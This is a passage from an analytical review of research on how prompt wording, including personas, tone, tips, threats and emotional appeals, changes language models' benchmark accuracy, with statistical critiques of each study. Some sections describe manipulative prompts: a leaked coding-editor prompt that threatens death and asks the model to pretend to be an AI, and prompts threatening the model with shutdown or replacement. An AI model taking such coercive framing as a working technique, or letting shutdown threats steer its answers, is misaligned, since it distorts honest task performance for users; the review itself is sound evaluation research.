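The two sets of results are compatible. A persona could make a model more generous in all 25 rounds of the social task without lowering its CCEI, because a generous chooser can be as consistent as a selfish one. The bomb game shows why such a change isn't an error. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest average winnings, $25, but someone who dislikes risk can reasonably prefer to open 30, which gives an average of $21 and a much smaller risk of losing everything.

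The finding on consistency may not hold for every persona or task. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Andrews also recommends keeping one role throughout each batch of questions, because the test concerns a single decision-maker and it is unclear whether answers in different roles should agree. Neither the consistency finding nor Wen's result settles whether personas affect factual accuracy, since a model can choose consistently without knowing any physics or law.

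### When to copy the human procedure

A human-matched score is the right measure for claims that compare a model with people, including the claim that it could stand in for them in a pilot study. The best comparison gives the model and people the same treatments as well as the same baseline. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 347 people to the baseline, the alternative price wording or the multiple-choice version, with instructions as close as possible to the model's. Wang and colleagues reused the human data from that baseline and had no human results for their own layout changes. In July 2026, they registered two experiments to collect such results, with 300 people on the investment and sharing tasks and 200 on the games. If people also become less consistent when all 25 questions appear on one page, Llama's and Qwen's lower scores will seem less peculiar to small models.

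Copying the human procedure doesn't make a model's answers vary as much as people's do. After adjusting for each game's range, the standard deviation of decisions was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. A hundred runs of GPT-4o are therefore a poor substitute for a hundred people, even if the average is similar.

A bank that plans to let a model invest its customers' savings needs to know what the model will choose under the bank's own instructions, which won't mention an experiment. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to pick between portfolios with different returns and risks, where "no choice is correct in the abstract". All twelve were risk averse, though to different degrees. Moving an option within the list, or adding one that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured one portfolio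 over another. A preference measured under laboratory instructions may therefore not hold under the bank's.

### Telling a model that it is a participant

People in an experiment know that they are in one, so strictly copying the procedure means telling the model too. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, which repeated three studies of how people think robots should behave. They kept the questions close to the original questionnaires and told the chat models "You are a participant in a research experiment." They adjusted the wording only to get answers in the right format, because choosing prompts that brought the answers closer to people's would have built in the agreement they were testing for.

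A participant role may also reduce refusals. Wang and colleagues quote a model from an earlier experiment that replied, "I cannot participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment". Refusals are probably less of a problem with newer models. In the baseline investment and sharing tasks, only one simulation, by Llama, produced any invalid answers, although the instruction to act as a human decision maker may have helped prevent them.

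One argument against the role is that it may hint at what the researcher expects. People who guess the purpose of an experiment sometimes change their behaviour to suit it. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, adding "Note that he relies on you" to the instructions made people more generous. A model's training data probably includes many descriptions of the dictator game, and the word "experiment" might make the model more likely to reproduce the published results.

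Wang and colleagues cite evidence that "male" and "female" personas can both shift a model's answers in the same direction compared with using no persona, which suggests that the presence of an identity label sometimes matters more than its meaning. They also note that outsiders write most text about a group, so a model assigned a persona from that group may imitate how outsiders describe it. The label "human" could have a similar problem, since people rarely state in writing that they are human.

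Unlike telling a model that it is human, the wording used by Wachowiak and colleagues has the advantage of being true, because a model under test is taking part in a research experiment. The Bergamo prompt combined both claims and left average accuracy unchanged, but that result comes from tasks with right answers. Wang and colleagues didn't test either claim separately, because every version of the investment task gave the model some human role and the games cast it as an assistant. Researchers could separate the effects of the two claims by running the same game with neither, with each one alone, and with both.

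## Polite, rude and commanding prompts

Multiple-choice tests have an answer key, so researchers can check whether a change of tone makes a model more accurate. Several groups have asked models the same questions politely, neutrally and rudely, and they disagree about which tone works best. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many questions they asked and how they judged whether an answer was correct.

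### Three pass marks for the same answers

Meincke and colleagues, at the Wharton School, asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times under each of four prompts. The baseline prompt opened with "What is the correct answer to this question" and ended by instructing the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is ...". An unformatted prompt left out that final instruction. The other two prompts changed the opening to "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

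The researchers then applied three pass marks, which required a model to answer a question correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The strictest suits work where no error is acceptable, and the most lenient suits a user who asks repeatedly and takes the majority answer. The table gives the approximate percentage of questions passed, calculated from the published margins over a 25% guessing rate.

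| Model | Prompt | All 100 runs | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | Unformatted | 22 | 30 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | "Please" | 24 | 31 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | "I order you" | 22 | 33 | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 30 | 33 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Unformatted | 17 | 23 | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | "Please" | 15 | 24 | 43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | "I order you" | 16 | 23 | 37 |

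At the strictest mark, "Please" and "I order you" both scored about 7 points below the baseline on GPT-4o and 13 to 15 points below it on GPT-4o-mini. At the majority mark, neither prompt differed significantly from the baseline on either model. The same answers can therefore suggest that courtesy and commands both lower scores or that neither has an effect, depending on the mark used.

The strict mark magnifies small losses of consistency. If runs are independent, a model that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. At 99%, the chance is only 37%, although average accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point.

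The drop at the strict mark may have little to do with tone. "Please" and "I order you" scored almost the same as the unformatted prompt, even though *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of the report, prints the format instruction with both. Either the baseline's opening question helps the models to be consistent, or the format instruction was missing from the other two prompts. Comparing "Please" with "I order you" is a fairer test of tone. Only one of those six comparisons was significant. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate at the majority mark was about 6 points higher with "Please".

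The report's remark that neither model significantly beat random guessing at the strictest mark also needs careful reading. The 25% guessing rate applies to someone who picks one option per question and repeats it in all 100 runs. Someone who guessed afresh in each run would have almost no chance of getting a question right even 51 times.

The wording made a large difference on individual questions. "Please" raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, far more than chance would produce over 100 runs. Such gains and losses mostly cancelled out across the test. A model that is almost undecided between two options might switch after any change of wording, so these results don't show that GPT-4o responds to courtesy itself. To test that, researchers would have to compare two equally polite openings.

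### Four points on fifty questions

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, ran a smaller test and found that GPT-4o averaged 84.8% accuracy with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, then put each one to GPT-4o in five tones, with ten runs per tone. The neutral version had no prefix. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the finding for Fortune in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*.

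A difference of four percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. ChatGPT also supplied the answer key, so two mistakes in the key could shift the result by as much as the whole effect.

In February 2026 the same researchers ran the questions again, as Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title, describe. GPT-4o's average accuracy in the two rounds was:

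| Round | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| 2026 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 82.6% |

These results give the headline very little support. The advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4, or a fifth of a question per run. Scores no longer rose steadily from polite to rude prompts, and neutral prompts fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. Both extremes still beat neutral by about 2 points, which Dobariya and Kumar report as significant, though it amounts to one question. They describe the model's sensitivity to tone on this test as weak or noisy. Fortune has since updated Quiroz-Gutierrez's article with a newer finding about computing costs but kept the headline.

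The 50 questions were too easy for some of the other models in the rerun. GPT-5-nano scored at least 99.2% in every tone and Gemini 2.5 Flash at least 97.2%. Scores this high leave little room for tone to make a difference, so they can't show that more advanced models are impervious to it, as Dobariya and Kumar suggest. On harder questions, GPT-5-nano was very sensitive to tone.

### Rerunning questions and sampling new ones

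The 2025 differences had very small p-values, such as 0.0001 for very rude against neutral. Dobariya and Kumar calculated them by comparing the total scores from ten runs in one tone with the totals from ten runs in another. GPT-4o gave mostly the same answers each time, so its totals varied little. Under the very polite prompts, they stayed between 80% and 82%. With so little variation, even a gap of one or two questions could produce a very small p-value. The test shows that the gap would probably reappear if someone put the same 50 questions to the same version of the model, but not whether it would reappear with 50 different questions.

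Suppose researchers ask *N* questions *K* times in each tone and average the difference in accuracy between two tones. If the questions are a random sample from some larger pool, the variance of that average is

(*V*<sub>questions</sub> + *V*<sub>runs</sub> / *K*) / *N*.

*V*<sub>questions</sub> is how much the true effect of tone varies from one question to another, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> is how much the difference varies between runs of the same question. A test across reruns accounts for only the second term, which shrinks towards zero as *K* grows, so with enough reruns even a tiny difference becomes significant.

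*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two sources data noise and prediction noise. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. GPT-4o's score on these 50 questions matters only as evidence about similar questions, so a claim that rudeness helps needs a margin of error that covers both kinds of noise.

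If, for example, a rude prompt turned two of the 50 questions from always wrong to always right and left the other 48 unchanged, every rerun would show a gain of exactly 4 points. The standard error across questions would be √(0.04 × 0.96/50), or 2.8 points, giving a 95% interval from about −1.4 to +9.4. Because that interval includes zero, the result would be compatible with no benefit on new questions, even though it was the same in every rerun.

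### Seven tones on 570 questions

The 2026 paper also includes a much larger test, with ten MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects. Dobariya and Kumar added two tones, flattery and threats. One flattering prefix calls the model "the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed", and one threat is "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

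| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8% | 78.1% | 89.8% | 60.5% |
| Very polite | 81.0% | 80.3% | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Polite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% |
| Neutral | 81.3% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 70.9% |
| Rude | 81.0% | 79.8% | 90.3% | 72.5% |
| Very rude | 81.2% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 67.0% |
| Threatening | 79.3% | 71.2% | 90.7% | 64.2% |

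Neutral was the best tone for GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Flash Lite, very rude had been the best tone on the 50 questions, 8 points above neutral, but it was now 4 points below neutral.

Flash Lite provides the most reliable evidence in the paper because Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones question by question. The model gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, so they could not test across reruns. Relative to neutral prompts, flattery lowered the score by 10.4 points (59 questions), threats by 6.7 (38 questions) and very rude prompts by 3.9 (22 questions). All three losses were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gains from polite and rude prompts were not.

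The researchers tested GPT-5-nano across reruns, but its 11-point loss under threats is too large for that to matter. Even if the two scores came from separate sets of 570 questions, the margin of error would be only about 5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.3-point gain under threats, which amounts to seven or eight questions, is much less certain. The 95% interval would include zero if the model's answers to more than about 15 of the 570 questions had switched between consistently right and consistently wrong. That many probably did, since tone had a significant effect on this model within 39 of the 57 subjects.

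Even the large losses may not be due to tone. The neutral prompt had no prefix, while the flattering and threatening prefixes were about 25 or 30 words long. An irrelevant prefix of the same length, such as a remark about the weather, might have hurt Flash Lite's performance just as much, but nobody tested one.

Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that tone sends a model into different modes of reasoning, and that threats make Gemini 2.5 Flash think harder but make GPT-5-nano spend its effort on safety checks. They call these modes speculative, and their only direct evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones. Some of GPT-5-nano's loss could have a simpler cause, such as a failure to give a readable answer letter when threatened.

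### When the model may only give a letter

Both tests required models to reply with a letter and no explanation. A model without hidden reasoning has to choose its answer immediately after reading the insult or compliment. If it can write out its working first, the text just before the answer is about the problem, and the prefix may have less influence.

In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) reran the same four models on the 570-question set, adding an instruction to reason step by step. The spread in this table is the gap between a model's best and worst tones.

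| Model | Neutral, letter only | Spread, letter only | Neutral, step by step | Spread, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 2.1 points | 87.8% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 11.1 points | 86.4% | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 1.3 points | 90.1% | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 12.5 points | 88.2% | 3.0 points |

The two large spreads nearly vanished, which fits the idea that letter-only answers make a model more sensitive to tone. But the researchers also rewrote all the prefixes to be 18 to 25 words long, set the temperature to zero for three of the models, and turned off hidden reasoning for the two Gemini models. The last change may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly more sensitive. GPT-5-nano fits the letter-only explanation less well, because it can reason in hidden text before giving a one-letter reply. A clean test would use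 the same prefixes and settings with both answer formats.

The new prefixes also gave instructions about length. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", and the neutral one asked for "the single letter", although the general instructions asked for full reasoning. Differences between these tones could come from how each model handled the contradiction. Tone, or the instructions that came with it, affected length. Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens per answer under the neutral prompt and 2,195 under the polite one. The longer answers scored no better, at 87.7% against 88.2%.

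Flash Lite scored lowest with the rude prompt, 3 points below neutral. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model got wrong under the rude prompt and right under the neutral one, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. Since the net difference was 17 questions, the model must have got eight right only under the rude prompt. Taken alone, a split of 25 to 8 has a p-value of about 0.005. But neutral and rude were the best and worst of seven tones, and correcting for all 21 possible pairs raises the p-value to about 0.1.

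### A test with the right margin of error

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) put 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, ten times each in very polite, neutral and very rude versions. They borrowed prefixes and the instruction to answer with only a letter from the original 50-question study, but calculated their margins of error across questions.

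Models usually did slightly worse with very rude prompts. In 36 comparisons between a very rude prompt and a neutral or very polite one, models scored higher with the gentler prompt in 27 and with the very rude prompt in five. Most differences were under 2 points. Of all 54 comparisons by subject, four were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. In three of the four, rudeness lowered the score, by 3.1 points for GPT-4o-mini on philosophy and by 3.2 and 1.9 points for Llama on philosophy and law. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini scored 2.1 points lower on philosophy with a very polite prompt than with a neutral one.

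The most convincing effect is Llama's loss of 1.9 points on the three humanities subjects combined (interval 0.7 to 3.1), which would remain significant after correcting for the 18 comparisons at that level. Some of the other published intervals aren't centred on their estimates, so the tables contain errors and marginal results deserve little trust. Nothing in the tables supports the claim that rudeness helps.

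Abusive prompts may have reduced accuracy more in older models. Ziqi Yin and colleagues tested eight levels of politeness in 2024, and Dobariya and Kumar summarise the results. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes when the prompt included "Answer this question you scumbag!" GPT-4 scored 76.5% at the rudest level and 75.8% at the politest. Its best and worst scores came at two neighbouring levels in between.

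### Ratings instead of right answers

Tone may matter more when people or programs rate the quality of a reply. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) scored 22,500 replies from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and toxicity. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%. The best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. These scores don't measure accuracy, so a curt reply to a rude question could lose marks for depth and still be correct.

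Models are also used as raters, where a change of tone can look like an improvement in ability when it isn't one. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked eight models to score from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the scores with human ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash's kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.48 when the prompt was either very rude or very deferential. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither extreme changed kappa by more than about 0.02.

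Under the neutral prompt, DeepSeek's scores averaged 0.54 above the human ones. Both extreme tones made it stricter, which moved its scores closer to the human average and raised agreement. That doesn't necessarily mean it had become a better judge, because the same shift would have lowered agreement with more lenient human raters. Across the seven models without built-in reasoning, Zhang and Li found that agreement tended to rise when tone moved a model's average towards the human average and fall when tone moved it away. Tone somewhat changed the order in which the models ranked the passages, but it hardly changed the quality of the ranking.

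They also wrote three versions of each tone, a check the multiple-choice studies lacked. One very deferential version cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, but the other two, which a politeness classifier rated the same, had no such effect. If the researchers had tested only the version that lowered kappa, they would have concluded that deference worsens the model's judgement, when the cause was some peculiarity of the wording.

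### Neutral wording as the baseline

A neutral tone is a safe choice for the standard-prompt score, though it is not always the best one. Across the eight combinations of model and answer format in the two 570-question tests, neutral prompts scored at most 2.1 points below the best tone. Polite and very polite prompts were at most 1.3 and 2.1 points behind. The rude, very rude, threatening and flattering tones each fell more than 2.1 points behind at least once, and flattery fell as much as 12.5 points behind. Someone looking for the best attainable score therefore has little to gain from trying insults and compliments, at least on these models.

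"Neutral" meant no prefix in one of those tests and a 22-word instruction in the other. GPT-4o's neutral score was the highest of the seven tones in the first test and the lowest in the second. A comparison that depends on a difference of 1 or 2 points therefore needs several neutral wordings as well as many questions. For a human-matched score, the prompt should be as polite as the instructions given to the human participants.

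The answer format deserves more attention than the tone. With a neutral prompt, Flash Lite scored 71% when it had to reply with a letter and 88% when it could write out its reasoning. Other changes between the two tests may explain some of that gap, but the gap is larger than any effect of tone in either test. A control prompt that includes "Do not explain" is neutral in tone but can still make a model score well below its ability.

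## Tips, threats and emotional appeals

Unlike rudeness, which only changes how a request sounds, a promised tip or a threat also attaches a consequence to the answer, even though nobody will pay or punish the model. In 2023, the idea spread that such wording makes models more accurate, based on evidence from models much weaker than today's.

### How the belief began

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added short sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to the end of ordinary prompts, a method they called EmotionPrompt. They tested 11 such sentences on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, using 24 simple tasks from the Instruction Induction set and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the simple tasks and 115% on the harder ones.

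The underlying averages are less dramatic. On BIG-Bench, 0 means random guessing and 100 means the level of a human expert.

| Tasks and prompts | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, prompts written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
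| BIG-Bench, prompts written by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

Both headline figures match the last column, which uses whichever sentence scored best on each task. The 115% is the average of two gains, 17% for the BIG-Bench prompts written by people and 213% for those written by a program. The second gain is so large because the starting score was barely above guessing. With a typical sentence and no worked examples, the average score on the simple tasks rose by 0.3 points, and GPT-4's fell from 80.8 to 79.0.

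Choosing the best of 11 sentences after seeing the scores produces a gain even if none of them has any effect. By chance, the top scorer among 11 equally good sentences will be about 1.6 standard deviations above their average, so random scatter of 2 points per task would account for the whole gap between the average sentence and the best one in the first row of the table. Some sentences also contained more than an emotional appeal. The best one on BIG-Bench combined a claim that the task was vital to the writer's career with a request for a confidence score and the main reasons for the answer.

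Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) listed 26 rules for writing prompts in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*. Rule 6 was to promise a tip for a better solution, and rule 10 was to include the phrase "You will be penalized". They reported that the rules improved GPT-4's accuracy by an average of 36.4%, but that average also covers rules such as giving worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the effect of tips.

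In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested tips separately after seeing a viral social media post about them. They gave GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as spotting sarcasm, and added a sentence about tipping to the end of each prompt.

| Final sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
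| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

Offering a $10 tip raised the smallest model's accuracy by almost 11 points and lowered the largest Llama's by 4. The test had 11,000 questions, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. But the smallest model's gain may have little to do with money, because the model's accuracy also rose almost 8 points when the researchers just rephrased the question as a command. GPT-3.5 scored nearly the same regardless of the reward offered.

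The viral post measured the length of GPT-4's replies, as the blog minimaxir pointed out in February 2024. The blog's author instead ran two informal tests. In the first, GPT-3.5 had to write stories of exactly 200 characters for rewards such as $500, world peace and front-row Taylor Swift tickets, or under threat of fines and death. In the second, GPT-4 wrote short news articles under 100 combinations of rewards and threats, and a GPT-4 rater scored them. One of the highest-scoring articles came from a prompt with neither. The author had a strong hunch that tips worked but judged both tests inconclusive.

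Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave the idea new publicity on the All-In podcast in May 2025. "All models tend to do better if you threaten them", he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript, and he specified threats of physical violence. Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* and other articles repeated the remark. Brin was chatting with an interviewer who had just described getting "sassy" with Gemini, and he cited no data.

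### The Wharton test

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, August 2025), from the Wharton group behind the "Please" and "I order you" experiment, tested tips and threats directly. It compared a baseline prompt with eight variations that each added text to it. Two offered the model a tip, one of $1,000 and the other of a trillion dollars. Three made threats. One threatened to punch the model, another to report it to HR, and the third read "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" A sixth variation used the career sentence from EmotionPrompt. The other two added longer texts, one a story about a mother with cancer and the other an email about shutting the model down.

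The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered each question 25 times under each of the nine prompts, at a temperature of 1.0. That makes 4,950 runs per model and prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

Five models and eight wordings give 40 comparisons with the baseline on each test. Five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. Chance would produce about two on each test at the usual 5% threshold, so wording probably had some effect. But 14 of the 15 significant differences involved the two Gemini models, and the other involved o4-mini. The two GPT-4o models had none.

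Most of the differences were small. On GPQA, for example, the career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 4 points, apparently upwards, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 6.5 points and a p-value of 0.002. Correcting for 40 comparisons would raise that p-value to 0.08. The width of the interval shows that the experiment could detect shifts of about 3 or 4 points on GPQA, but it would probably have missed a one-point gain from a tip.

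Meincke and colleagues conclude that "Threats and rewards don't work." That is sound advice for someone choosing a prompt for an unfamiliar model, but it is less accurate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accounted for nine of the 15 significant differences.

### A gain of ten points

The story about the mother raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the engineering questions by close to 10 points, the only notable improvement in the experiment. The prompt casts the model as an expert who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment" and has the chance to pretend to be an AI. A predecessor "was killed for not validating their work", and good work will earn $1 billion. Willison had already reported nearly the same text in *Leaked Windsurf prompt* in February 2025, after finding it inside Windsurf, an AI coding editor.

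The prompt combines an expert persona, an emotional appeal, a death, a payment and a hint about checking one's work, and any of these could have raised the score. Money alone probably wasn't the cause, since neither of the plain tips produced a notable gain. The persona is a better candidate. In a later Wharton experiment, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was a world-class engineering expert raised its MMLU-Pro score by 8.9 points, with no mention of cancer or money. That test used 300 questions from three fields, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. The hint about checking might also have led the model to write out more of its working. Adding the ingredients one at a time could show which of them raised the score.

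Anyone who wants the highest score from Gemini 2.0 Flash on engineering questions has a reason to try this prompt, but they should confirm the gain on new questions. The 10-point gain amounts to ten questions on a 100-question test, and it was the largest among 80 comparisons.

### When the model answers the email

The other long prompt was an email from "Dan" to "Ethan". It asked Ethan to submit the test question to a language model and warned that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored significantly worse with this prompt on GPQA, and both Gemini models' scores dropped sharply on MMLU-Pro. The researchers found that the models often discussed the email instead of answering the question.

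That was a reasonable reading of the prompt, because the email contains a request for Ethan to pass on a question but no request for the reader to answer one. A marking program checks for an answer letter, so it gives a helpful reply to Ethan a zero, the same score as a wrong answer about quantum mechanics.

A score on such a test is the product of two quantities:

score = share of runs in which the model attempts the question × accuracy when it does.

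Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right whenever it tries. If it responds to the email instead of the question in a quarter of its runs, its score falls to 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, although it knows as much physics as before. A real loss of ability would lower the 60%. Testers can distinguish the two causes by counting replies without an answer separately, although the comparison is only approximate if the model is more likely to skip hard questions. The 45% would still be the relevant figure for a company whose model regularly reads forwarded emails.

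The email prompt and the cancer story both changed scores a lot, at least on the Gemini models, which shows that this test could detect an effect of wording. The plain tips and threats changed scores much less. The Bergamo experiment had no treatment that was sure to change accuracy, so its null result was hard to interpret.

### Swings on single questions

Meincke and colleagues also report that the added wordings "significantly changed performance on individual questions". The largest gain on GPQA was 36 points and the largest loss was 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest loss was 35. They recommend simple, clear instructions because nobody can predict which questions a wording will help.

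With only 25 runs per prompt, chance can produce large differences between prompts. If a model gets a question right half the time under both prompts, the standard error of the difference is 14 points. By the binomial distribution, a gain of 36 points (nine more correct answers out of 25) would then happen by chance in about one comparison in 130, compared with about one in 20,000 for a question that the model gets right 90% of the time.

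With 198 questions, eight wordings and five models, the experiment made 7,920 comparisons on GPQA, and MMLU-Pro added 4,000 more. If the model was about equally likely to answer correctly or incorrectly in a tenth of the GPQA comparisons, about six gains of 36 points or more should occur even if the wording had no effect, and the largest would typically be around 44 points. Testing every comparison at the 5% significance level could produce up to about 600 false positives across both benchmarks. The online summary of the study mentions neither a test for swings on individual questions nor a correction for the number of comparisons, so it does not rule out chance.

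But the published swings may be averages over several models, because with 25 runs under each prompt every difference would be a multiple of 4 points, and 35 is not. If they combine all five models, each accuracy rests on 125 runs, the standard error of a difference is at most 6.3 points, and luck could not plausibly explain a gain of 36. The email could still explain the losses, since a question that both Gemini models ignored could lose up to 40 points in a five-model average.

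The 63-point gap between "Please" and "I order you" in the group's first report is better evidence that wording affects answers to individual questions. Meincke and colleagues did not correct its p-value for the number of questions, but the gap was nine times the largest standard error possible with 100 runs per prompt, so it would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

Choosing the best-scoring prompt for each question from 25 runs is risky in practice. Most of the chosen prompts would have scored best partly by luck, and their advantage would shrink in a second test. Rerunning the question with the largest difference 100 times under each prompt would take only 200 model calls and would show whether the effect was real.

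### A baseline that begins with a compliment

Meincke and colleagues included a standing instruction, or system prompt, in every request, even in the baseline they describe as having no specific prompt variation. The instruction was "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The first Wharton report and Basil and colleagues' study of personas used it too.

The phrase "a very intelligent assistant" is a persona by the definition used here, and it is also flattering. All nine prompts included it, so it doesn't make the comparisons unfair, but it means they measure the effect of a tip or threat on a model that the prompt has already praised and told to follow instructions. If a compliment and a promise of money work in the same way, the compliment could already have produced some of the effect that the promise would have had alone. The Bergamo control had a similar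 problem because it already asked for accuracy.

The first report found no noticeable change in average performance without the system prompt. This is only partly reassuring, because the check covered GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models on which none of the August wordings had a significant effect. The Gemini models, which did respond to wording, were not in that first experiment. The cancer story also gave the model a second identity, an expert pretending to be an AI, on top of the intelligent assistant. Repeating the August comparisons on Gemini 2.0 Flash with an empty system prompt would show whether calling the model intelligent mattered.

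### Emotional openings on newer models

Later experiments mostly agree with the Wharton averages. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 questions from six tests, preceded by a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, especially in school mathematics and medicine, but results varied more on questions about social situations. Stronger wording, such as "extremely" afraid, made only a modest further difference on the medical questions. Sentences written by human volunteers led to the same conclusion as those written by GPT-4o.

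Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to pick one of the six emotions for each question. This improved accuracy more reliably than using the same emotion for every question did, on average across the six. Unlike the best-sentence scores for EmotionPrompt, these results came from questions the program had not seen in training, so they aren't inflated by picking the best option after seeing the scores. The benefit may still come from having six different openings to choose from, rather than from their emotional content. Repeating the experiment with six unemotional openings would help test this.

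Anand informally tested 40 models on ten multiplication problems each. Promising $500 lowered accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, a difference well within chance. A frantic plea that included "My life depends on it!" lowered it by 3.5 points (p = 0.012), but correcting for the ten wordings tested would raise the p-value to 0.12.

Very small models are less predictable. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), offering money lowered the performance score of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-v0.3 by about 2%, and threatening punishment lowered it slightly more. In *Under Pressure* (2026), by contrast, the even smaller Qwen 3.5 0.8B did better with threatening wording than with calm wording, fully passing the hidden tests in nine of 20 runs compared with one of 20. Wording that sought approval did as well as the threats. All eight prompts had some emotional tone, so there was no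 plain control, and either the threats could have helped the model or the calm wording could have hurt it. The 20 runs also covered only four tasks.

### Threats and orders on models from 2026

The Bergamo test, in which an offer of $0.50 per correct answer left average accuracy unchanged, included models released up to March 2026. The most informative test of threats on recent models is *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026), by a different Kumar from the one who co-wrote the politeness studies. Kumar tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 291 tasks with three runs each. Some questions had no answer, and the model was supposed to say so. Others required it to ask for clarification or find mistakes in a draft solution.

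Kumar wrote 30 threats to the model's survival, such as shutdown or replacement. Adding a threat alone changed accuracy by less than 3 points on every model, which is within the margin of error for 873 runs per prompt. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the threat's effect, because most models also had to reason in a scratchpad, and the scratchpad instructions differed between the two prompts. Adding about 200 tokens of neutral text made no significant difference to ten of the 11 models, so the harm from the Wharton email probably came from its content rather than its length.

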